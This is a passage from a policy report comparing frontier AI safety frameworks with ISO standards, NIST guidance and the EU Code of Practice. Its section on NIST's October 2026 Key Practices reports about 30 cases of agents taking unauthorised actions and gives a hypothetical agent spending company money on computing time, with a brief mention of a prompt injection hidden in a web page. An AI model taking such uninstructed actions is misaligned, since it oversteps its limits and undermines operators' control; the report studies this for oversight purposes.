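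Under ISO 31000, an organisation first establishes the scope, context and criteria for managing risk. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those it doesn't accept. Throughout, it consults the people affected, monitors the results and keeps records.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. On this definition, a delayed product launch is a risk to a company, and so is an unexpectedly popular product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The paper uses ISO 31000 to structure its analysis but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because the main purpose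 of safety work on frontier AI is to prevent harm to people. A developer that cites ISO 31000 should make clear whose objectives it means.

Ziosi and her co-authors point out that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to determine risks according to the system's intended use and the setting in which people will use it. This is manageable for software that reads X-rays, but harder for a general-purpose model, which may have millions of users who do things its developer never planned for.

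### The Oxford comparison

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks with these standards is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and also draws on Guide 51 and on ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. The five were chosen because they were among the longest established, and the paper does not rank them. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system, so its findings don't show how well the five companies would meet that standard.

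The paper covers each stage of risk management and makes recommendations for a future standard on frontier AI. The table gives some of its main points.

| Stage | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the frameworks | Recommendation for a future standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Accountable top managers, separate oversight, adequate resources | Incident reporting, testing by third parties | Define when to bring in outside experts |
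| Risk criteria | Measures of likelihood and consequences, attention to combined risks | Capability thresholds for specific dangers | Justify thresholds and link them to severity and likelihood |
| Identification | A broad search for sources of risk and possible events | A set list of catastrophic risks | Explain how the company finds new risks |
| Analysis | Several complementary techniques | Model evaluations, with early warning signs that trigger deeper tests | Explain how test results translate into a level of risk |
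| Evaluation | Checks before and after safeguards, with records | Specific outcomes, such as "do not release" | Set out the possible decisions in advance |
| Treatment | Justified plans, a check on the remaining risk | Misuse filters, staged release | Show how well safeguards work |

The standards give a procedure for finding risks rather than a list of them. Most of the frameworks begin with a list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and explain how the company will assess each item. Meta's is a partial exception, since it describes using workshops with outside experts and threat scenarios to look for new risks. A list makes a company more likely to test for the worst dangers that experts already know about, but a danger missing from the list could go untested.

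The paper's main criticism of the frameworks is about their thresholds. Companies usually describe these in terms of what a model can do, and explain little about why they drew the line there or how likely the resulting harm is. It is also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks means the same risk as "high" for biology. In aviation, by contrast, the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

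A developer could reply that it uses capability thresholds because nobody can estimate the probabilities. Aviation has long records of flights and accidents, but there is no comparable record of pandemics that people started with help from an AI model. A company can at least observe whether its model passes a test. This is a good reason not to demand a figure like aviation's, but a less convincing one for leaving a threshold unexplained. Ziosi and colleagues' recommendations allow qualitative criteria if the company explains why it chose them and how it dealt with uncertainty.

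The frameworks also include practices that could improve the standards. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but doesn't include a quick first check for signs of dangerous capabilities, like the one Microsoft uses to decide when a model needs fuller testing. The general standards usually don't provide for outside testing of the kind OpenAI describes. Under some frameworks, companies also test a model with added software tools, since users will probably add them after release.

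The comparison is limited as evidence about safety because it covers published documents, and the researchers acknowledge several times that companies may do things internally that they don't describe. The frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, and companies revise them often. In their 2026 paper on open problems, the Oxford researchers are also more cautious about merging the two traditions. They write that emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. They sort the unsolved problems into scientific disagreements, conflicts with established frameworks, and failures to carry out agreed practices. A new standard could help most with the last group, but it won't resolve the scientific disagreements.

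### Reasons to cite these standards, and reasons for caution

A shared vocabulary helps prevent misunderstandings. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the criteria for accepting it. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the earlier stage of risk analysis. If a company writes that it has "completed its evaluations", a reader might think it has judged the risk acceptable when it has only finished testing. ISO defines its risk-management terms in a separate vocabulary, ISO 31073, which is free to read.

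Auditability is the other main advantage. An outside certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, kept records and followed up on failures. The auditors that Illinois will require could also borrow from the established rules for management-system audits, which cover matters such as auditors' competence and impartiality, though not how to judge a test for biological risks.

A certificate for a management system can't establish that a company's models are safe, but a customer could easily take it to mean that an outsider has confirmed they are. Anthropic wrote that its certification provides "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. This is a claim about the company's processes. To judge whether the models are safe, a customer would need the test results, the criteria and evidence that the safeguards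 work.

ISO also charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page text. To help readers who don't have a copy, a developer's framework could explain in the developer's own words what it does to meet each requirement. The developer could also publish its statement of applicability with sensitive details removed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the five tests

ISO/IEC 42001 does well on the five tests from the first section. SC 42 prepared it under the ISO/IEC Directives, and the committee has wide participation. More than 35 national bodies sent over 250 experts to its April meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). ISO/IEC 23894 comes from the same committee, and ISO 31000 comes from an ISO committee on risk management that follows the same rules.

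Balance is harder to judge. The 28 outside organisations that ISO lists in liaison with SC 42 can take part in its work but can't vote. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. None of the 28 specialises in biosecurity or catastrophic risk from AI. People with that expertise can join through their national bodies, but whether they do, and whether anyone listens to them, varies by country.

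The members agreed in ISO/IEC 42001 that an organisation working with AI should have a policy, assess its risks and check its own performance. The standard doesn't address how capable a model must be before its developer should withhold it, so they didn't have to agree on that. A developer can accurately call ISO/IEC 42001 a consensus standard for managing AI, but the consensus doesn't extend to the thresholds in the developer's own framework.

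CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026, and its rules require the standards organisations of 34 countries to adopt it as a national standard. If "national standards" in California's law include those of other countries, ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify under two of the law's three categories.

### ISO/IEC projects on general-purpose models

SC 42 has started to address newer systems, though mostly their vocabulary and testing. A draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) would add generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's terminology standard. The amendment would not automatically apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which cites the 2022 edition by date. The committee is also working on ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is contributing material on how benchmarking fits into implementation.

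The most relevant project for safety frameworks is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. It would standardise ways of testing generative AI, including benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It was still a proposal when the committee met in April. A common method would make developers' results easier to compare, but each developer would still need to decide which results were too dangerous.

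ISO/IEC 26200, on large language models, is at an earlier stage and may not help much. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) records in its catalogue entry *ISO/IEC NP 26200* that voting on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025. By 27 January, ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* listed it as a preliminary work item, which suggests that members weren't ready to start a full project. The proposed scope includes risk management but excludes proprietary language models. Unless the committee changes that, the standard wouldn't apply to the closed models that several leading developers sell.

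Unlike any of these ISO/IEC projects, a US national project is specifically about catastrophic risks from frontier models. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, researchers, public agencies and civil society to help write INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. INCITS, the body in charge, is an ANSI-accredited standards developer, so the result could be a formal consensus standard.

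## NIST guidance and its status as a national standard

The INCITS project may eventually produce a formal US standard on frontier AI risks. For now, the closest American documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST describes its main AI documents as voluntary guidance, although the agency's name might suggest that everything it publishes is a national standard.

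NIST does issue standards in a stricter sense, the Federal Information Processing Standards, which cover subjects such as encryption and are compulsory for federal agencies. Its AI guidance is not part of that series. ANSI, the US member of ISO, has not approved the guidance as an American National Standard either. On the narrower reading of California's law, a developer that cites only this guidance has therefore not cited a national standard. The case for the broader reading depends on how NIST writes its documents and how widely companies use them.

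### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it in January 2023, after more than 240 organisations had commented on drafts. The framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and encourages staff to take risks seriously.
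- Map: it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it tests for those risks and tracks them over time.
- Manage: it ranks the risks, decides what to do about them and follows up.

Suppose a developer has mapped the risk that its new model could help someone with little training make a pathogen. Under the measure function, the company chooses tests for the most significant risks first and records any risks it can't measure. It might ask the model why certain laboratory experiments failed and compare the model's answers with trained virologists' answers. People who didn't build the model should take part in the assessment. The company documents the results and their limitations, and repeats the tests as the model changes. If the model outperforms the virologists, managers use that result under the manage function to decide whether to continue.

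NIST doesn't specify what score is too high. As with ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The framework advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but it includes no test for deciding when to stop.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommends that frontier developers start with the four functions and add more specific guidance. The paper applied this approach to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. It found gaps in risk governance, in pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and in post-release monitoring. The functions are therefore a useful checklist for a safety framework, but they don't supply its thresholds.

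The 2023 text was still the current version in April 2026, according to AI Era's unsigned reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. NIST was revising the text but had not released a new draft.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or use. CIO Dive reported that NIST released a draft profile for generative AI in April 2024, with about 400 suggested actions and input from a public working group of 2,500 members. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) dates the final version to 26 July that year. In that version, NIST cut the list to about 200 actions covering twelve risks.

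Two of those risks also appear in most safety frameworks: access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Most of the others, such as false statements and copyright infringement, have little to do with catastrophes. The suggested actions include preparing procedures to deactivate a system when necessary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

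A developer that writes "we follow the Generative AI Profile" could mean almost any selection from this list. Naming the actions it has adopted for biological and cyber risks would be more informative. AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1* found no update to the profile by early 2026, and no extension to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Two drafts of AI 800-1

AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, comes closer to the subject matter of safety frameworks. The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, wrote the guidelines for developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse, not accidents.

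The institute has released two drafts of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first came out in July 2024, with comments open until 9 September, and the second on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. Both have seven objectives, which range from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the company manages it. The table compares some of the details.

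| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the text | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines" |
| Limits on risk | Decide what level is unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to suitable mitigations, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Release when risk isn't adequately managed | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
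| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Choose people able to do the task, with independence as one factor |
| Theft of the model | Adjust or halt development until the risk is within set thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the company adequately manages the risk |

A threat profile describes who might misuse a model, how, and with what result. Under the first draft, a company would set a limit for each profile. It might decide not to release a model that lets a biology student complete a dangerous procedure that usually requires an expert. Under the second draft, it would list safeguards for a model with that ability and explain why they are adequate. This gives outsiders no stated limit to hold the company to, though it can be a sensible way to plan.

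The second draft is stronger in other respects. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST added long appendices on model evaluations, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also gave more attention to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could do without it, and to models whose weights anyone can download. But NIST's summary of the main changes doesn't mention that the thresholds were removed, so a developer would have to compare the drafts to notice.

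This makes an undated reference to AI 800-1 ambiguous. A company that promised in October 2024 to follow the guidelines was promising to set thresholds. By February 2025, readers could take the same promise to refer to a draft that no longer recommended them. A company can avoid this by citing the "second public draft, January 2025", but it should also explain which practices it follows, because NIST presents them as examples that may not suit every situation.

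There is no sign of a final version of the misuse guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* records no step after the consultation closed in March 2025. NIST has since published later documents in the series, including NIST (2026), a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. A developer can still use the misuse guidelines as detailed advice, but it shouldn't present them as an approved standard, or even as NIST's settled view.

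### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, is at an even earlier stage. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026 to inform an initial public draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a meeting that NIST held in January to gather more input.

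The profile adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three focus areas, according to Mondaq, are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each, NIST suggests how urgently organisations should pursue particular security outcomes. It is also preparing sets of more specific controls to accompany the profile.

A frontier developer could use the first focus area to plan how it protects its models and data. The third covers AI-assisted attacks, a risk that also appears in safety frameworks, but from the potential victim's point of view. An electricity company could use it to prepare for such attacks. The developer of the model used in them would still need its own rule on how much hacking capability a model can have and still be released.

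In May 2026, NIST was aiming to publish the next draft that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). It is unclear whether NIST did, so a developer should check for a newer version before citing the December text.

### Zero drafts

NIST has also started a project that could turn some of its work into formal consensus standards. In March 2025, it announced a pilot of "zero drafts", detailed proposals for standards bodies to use as a starting point. NIST aims to speed up standardisation and involve people who don't normally join technical committees.

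NIST first asks the public which topics to cover and publishes an outline for each one it selects. It then writes a zero draft, revises it in response to comments, and submits it to a standards body, whose members can change it or decline to take it up. NIST says that zero drafts "ultimately will be NIST proposals", whatever input it receives.

The pilot covers two topics. The first is public documentation of AI models and datasets. NIST released a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reported. The second is testing and evaluation, for which NIST published an outline in July 2025. The draft on testing and evaluation will provide a general framework, and each organisation will set its own requirements.

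Neither topic is specific to catastrophic risk. A standard on documentation could still make developers' transparency reports easier to compare, and one on testing could help them describe their evaluations consistently. NIST looks for topics with an established body of research, so it is unlikely to choose thresholds for dangerous capabilities for now.

### The ten Key Practices of October 2026

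On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". "Super intelligence", or SI, had been the federal government's term for AI since an executive order in September.

The document is about AI agents that exceed their instructions while a developer is training or testing them. Four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

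NIST's centre for frontier AI, now called CAISSI, wrote the practices with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov reports that Task Group 8 of NIST's industry consortium, which works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, gave feedback. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society.

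The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the prepare stage, a developer assesses the risks and starts work only if its senior leaders are satisfied with them. In the report stage, it tells affected parties what happened, meets its legal reporting duties and voluntarily shares further details with CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies don't set a level of risk at which leaders should refuse to go ahead.

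The agencies also define an "SI control incident", which National Law Review describes as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

Suppose a company is testing an agent on a programming task, and the agent decides on its own to buy computing time with the company's money. This is a control incident if it breaks the operator's limits and is significant. If the agent makes the purchase because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in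 that the AI system, rather than an attacker, causes the problem.

The Mitiga executive criticises the document for addressing developers and not the organisations their agents might harm. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and by his account none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent. Under the practices, developers should notify affected organisations and share evidence with them, but the document offers little advice on how those organisations should protect themselves. Mitiga sells services of that kind.

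NIST calls the SI incident practices it issued with NSA and CISA a "voluntary document", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The document is unlikely to qualify as a federal substitute for California's incident-reporting rules, because sharing information with CAISSI is optional.

The practices may later become part of broader guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main cybersecurity incident guide to cover AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

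### NIST's guidance and the five tests

The table applies the five tests to AI 800-1, which had two public consultations, and to the Key Practices.

| Test | AI 800-1 | Key Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone could comment on both drafts | A broad workshop came first, but the reported feedback on the text came from one task group |
| Balance | Comments came from several interests, with no limit on any group's influence | NIST planned the task group for organisations that develop and evaluate agents |
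| Due process | NIST published drafts and deadlines, but decided itself how to resolve conflicting comments | Reports mention no public draft |
| Appeal | No impartial appeal for commenters | No impartial appeal for the task group |
| Consensus | NIST could proceed without it | The agencies could proceed without it |

Neither document passes all five tests. AI 800-1 does well on openness and partly meets the one for due process, but commenters only advise NIST. NIST could have removed the thresholds even if every biosecurity expert had objected. NIST consulted more broadly on the AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile, but commenters on those documents also had only an advisory role.

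Zero drafts are a partial exception, because once a standards body accepts the proposal, its own rules on voting and appeals apply.

### The argument from comment and use

The case for treating NIST's documents as national standards is that the lack of a formal vote makes little practical difference. NIST is a national agency with relevant expertise, and many interested parties comment on its drafts and can change the text. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, said that NIST adopted many of the group's recommendations in the second draft of AI 800-1. A large consultation may even include more people with relevant knowledge than a standards committee does.

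Wide use can also give guidance an effect that NIST did not formally claim for it. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework a "widely-used standard". It adds that even the draft Cyber AI Profile is an early sign of how regulators, auditors and opponents in court may judge reasonable practice. In the National Law Review, Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's consortium, makes a similar prediction about the Key Practices.

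State legislators have also given some NIST guidance legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law offers companies a defence if they substantially comply with the latest Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A California court could give "national standards" a similarly broad meaning, although California's clause does not name NIST.

This argument is strongest for the AI Risk Management Framework, which is final, has been public for years and went through broad consultation. It is weaker for AI 800-1, because a draft awaiting revision can't yet have settled acceptance, and for the Key Practices, which are too new to have a record of use. Evidence of wide use also has to show which parts of a document developers follow. If ten developers cite the framework but each follows different parts of it, they have accepted a vocabulary more than a set of practices.

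### Changes in NIST's mandate since 2025

The opposing argument is that a national standard should not depend on one agency, which must follow the priorities of the government in power. NIST can revise its guidance without the consent of the companies or experts who helped to write it, while an ISO committee needs the votes of many countries to change a standard.

The instructions NIST receives can change quickly, as events since January 2025 show. The second draft of AI 800-1 cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as part of its basis, and President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft came out. In June, the Commerce Department reorganised the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management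 Framework.

The centre's relationship with developers also changed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The secretary had also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and for developing best practices.

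The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, now requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The new words don't yet change what the guidance covers. The order gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Business Today reports, and agencies don't have to rewrite historical documents. But the president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition and consider whether it should expand or replace the old one. If Congress adopts a different definition and NIST uses it in future guidance, the scope of that guidance could change.

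Political control doesn't necessarily weaken the guidance. The administration that removed "safety" from the institute's name also published the Key Practices, which cover agents that escape human control, a subject outside the scope of AI 800-1. But a later administration could withdraw them just as easily.

A dated reference protects a developer from these changes too. If the developer also describes the document as government guidance and lists the practices it follows, the description will stay accurate however the courts interpret "national standards".

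## The EU Code of Practice and the unfinished European standards

A developer that follows NIST's guidance can't be sure what legal credit it will get in California. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, specifies what a company gains by following a code of practice and what more it gains by following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A code for the most advanced models has existed since July 2025, but there is no harmonised standard for them, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

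### Three routes to compliance

The Act's strictest rules on models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they sign a code of practice.

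Under Article 55(2) of the Act, as published in an annotated text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds a third route, "alternative adequate means".

| Route | What the company does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Follows the commitments in the code | A recognised way to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
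| Harmonised standard | Meets the standard | A presumption that it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Alternative means | Explains its own method | Nothing automatic, because the Commission has to assess the method |

Article 40 contains the general rule on the presumption. If a harmonised standard covered only tests for hacking ability, a company that met it would not have to prove separately that its hacking tests were adequate, but it would still have to show that it had dealt with biological risks. Article 56 covers codes of practice, which should address, among other things, how providers identify and manage systemic risks.

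European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents its code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only a harmonised standard carries the presumption of conformity. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU.

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code loses its simplest evidence of compliance and has to show in some other way that it has met Article 55, but it has not automatically broken the law. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including through fines, began a year later.

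### How the Code was written and who signed it

Independent experts appointed by the Commission chaired the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the drafters' account that, by the third draft, hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society had taken part and there had been three rounds of feedback. The trade article *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models* puts the final number of contributors at over 1,000.

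The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

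More companies have signed the Code than have to apply its safety chapter. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed the whole Code, but the safety chapter applies to it only if it provides a model with systemic risk. For frontier safety, xAI's partial signature may matter more than several of the full ones.

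### What the Safety and Security chapter asks of a framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter, which consists of ten commitments. The first is to adopt a safety and security framework. It must describe how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and include:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests, and why it chose them
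- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including tiers of risk
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- estimates of when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead, and how
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work
- how the company will update the framework.

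Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In biology, for instance, it might define a tier by how often untrained people complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help.

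The Code doesn't fix an acceptable level of risk, so the two companies in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, whose limits were a hundred times apart, could still choose different limits. But each would have to justify its limit in its framework and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Each would also have to give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it.

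The Code also has a rule about when to stop, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it where necessary.

The Code's security rules require companies to plan for at least two threats: insiders, and a group equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Each company decides whether its models need protection against anyone more capable, such as a foreign intelligence service.

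Before releasing a model, a signatory must also send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. California has fewer requirements for what a framework contains, but it requires developers to publish the framework itself.

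Under the chapter, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions. In their model reports, they must describe how far their security measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance. The chapter gives RAND's report on protecting model weights as an example, so the drafters were evidently willing to use a research report where no formal standard was suitable.

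### "State of the art" and "best practice"

Unlike California's legislature, the drafters of the Code defined the terms they used for good practice. The glossary of the safety chapter contains these definitions:

- Best practice: the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and reducing those risks at a given time.
- State of the art: the leading edge of research, governance and technology in the field, which "goes beyond best practice".
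- Appropriate: suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art framework, and to model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates that are at least state of the art. Safeguards and monitoring after release usually have to be "appropriate", which gives companies more choice. But companies will often still need state-of-the-art methods for these unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

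California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" is close to the Code's definition of best practice, since both depend on what the industry accepts. California does not specify which companies make up the industry, but the Code limits it to the small group whose models pose systemic risks. A Californian court could find the Code's definition helpful but would not have to follow it. Because the definition leaves out biosecurity researchers, a method could be best practice even if most of them thought it inadequate.

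Companies have to do more to meet the test of state of the art than to meet industry consensus. A company that adopts a practice most developers already follow has a good argument that it meets industry consensus, but it has not shown that it is at the forefront. METR, which tests frontier models, takes this view in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which interprets the first commitment as requiring developers to "meet and exceed" best practices.

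Taken literally, the definition could require a company to use a method that doesn't exist, which would be unreasonable. Suppose researchers publish an excellent test for biological risks and every developer adopts it within a year. The test is now best practice, so it can't also go "beyond best practice", even if nobody has invented a better one. The AI Office could instead ask whether a better method was available when the company chose its test. This fits the chapter's instruction to interpret commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

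The state of the art also changes without a vote or a new edition, so a promise to follow it works like an undated reference to a standard, except that no document records what changed and when. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least state of the art and, once they have a model on the market, assess at least every twelve months whether the frameworks are still adequate. They must also keep a record of why they relied on a particular practice and show it to the AI Office on request. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is supposed to help companies apply the Code consistently.

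CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence what other countries expect. The chapter is unusual for a minimum standard because it requires companies to do better than most of their competitors on some points. This requirement makes more sense if it is meant to stop the industry from adopting a weak practice and calling it consensus.

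### Outside evaluation before release

For example, if most leading developers gave an outside laboratory one week to test each new model with its safeguards switched on, a developer that did the same could accurately tell California that it follows an industry-consensus best practice. If it promised this testing in its framework and kept the promise, it would probably comply with that part of the law.

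Signatories to the EU Code must give outside evaluators adequate time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, so one week would probably be too short. Signatories must also provide suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing only the protected version may show that the model refuses to help make a pathogen, but not what it could do if someone removed the safeguards.

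Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and must match what likely attackers could do. If a research group has just published a better way to retrain a model to stop refusing requests, evaluators might have to use it, even if the developer's competitors haven't adopted it yet.

| Developer's practice | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| No outside evaluation | Allowed if the framework describes this accurately | Not allowed unless an exception applies |
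| One week with safeguards on, like most competitors | Fits "industry-consensus best practice" | Probably falls short on time and access |
| At least 20 business days with the least protected version and current techniques | Exceeds what most competitors do | Probably sufficient |
| No qualified evaluator available after an early public search | Allowed if the framework describes this accurately | Allowed, but the company must account for the extra uncertainty |

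The Code's one other exception lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The comparison must cover the model's capabilities, its safeguards, and the ways it could cause harm.

Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. A laboratory that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this condition. It is less clear how the AI Office would treat one that earned a tenth of its income that way, and a formal standard on evaluations could usefully set a limit.

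### JTC 21 and the late standards

CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, are responsible for writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, is preparing standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a machine. These standards do not address the duties of frontier developers under Article 55. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the standards apply to the tool.

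The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too. They published the first standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still in development.

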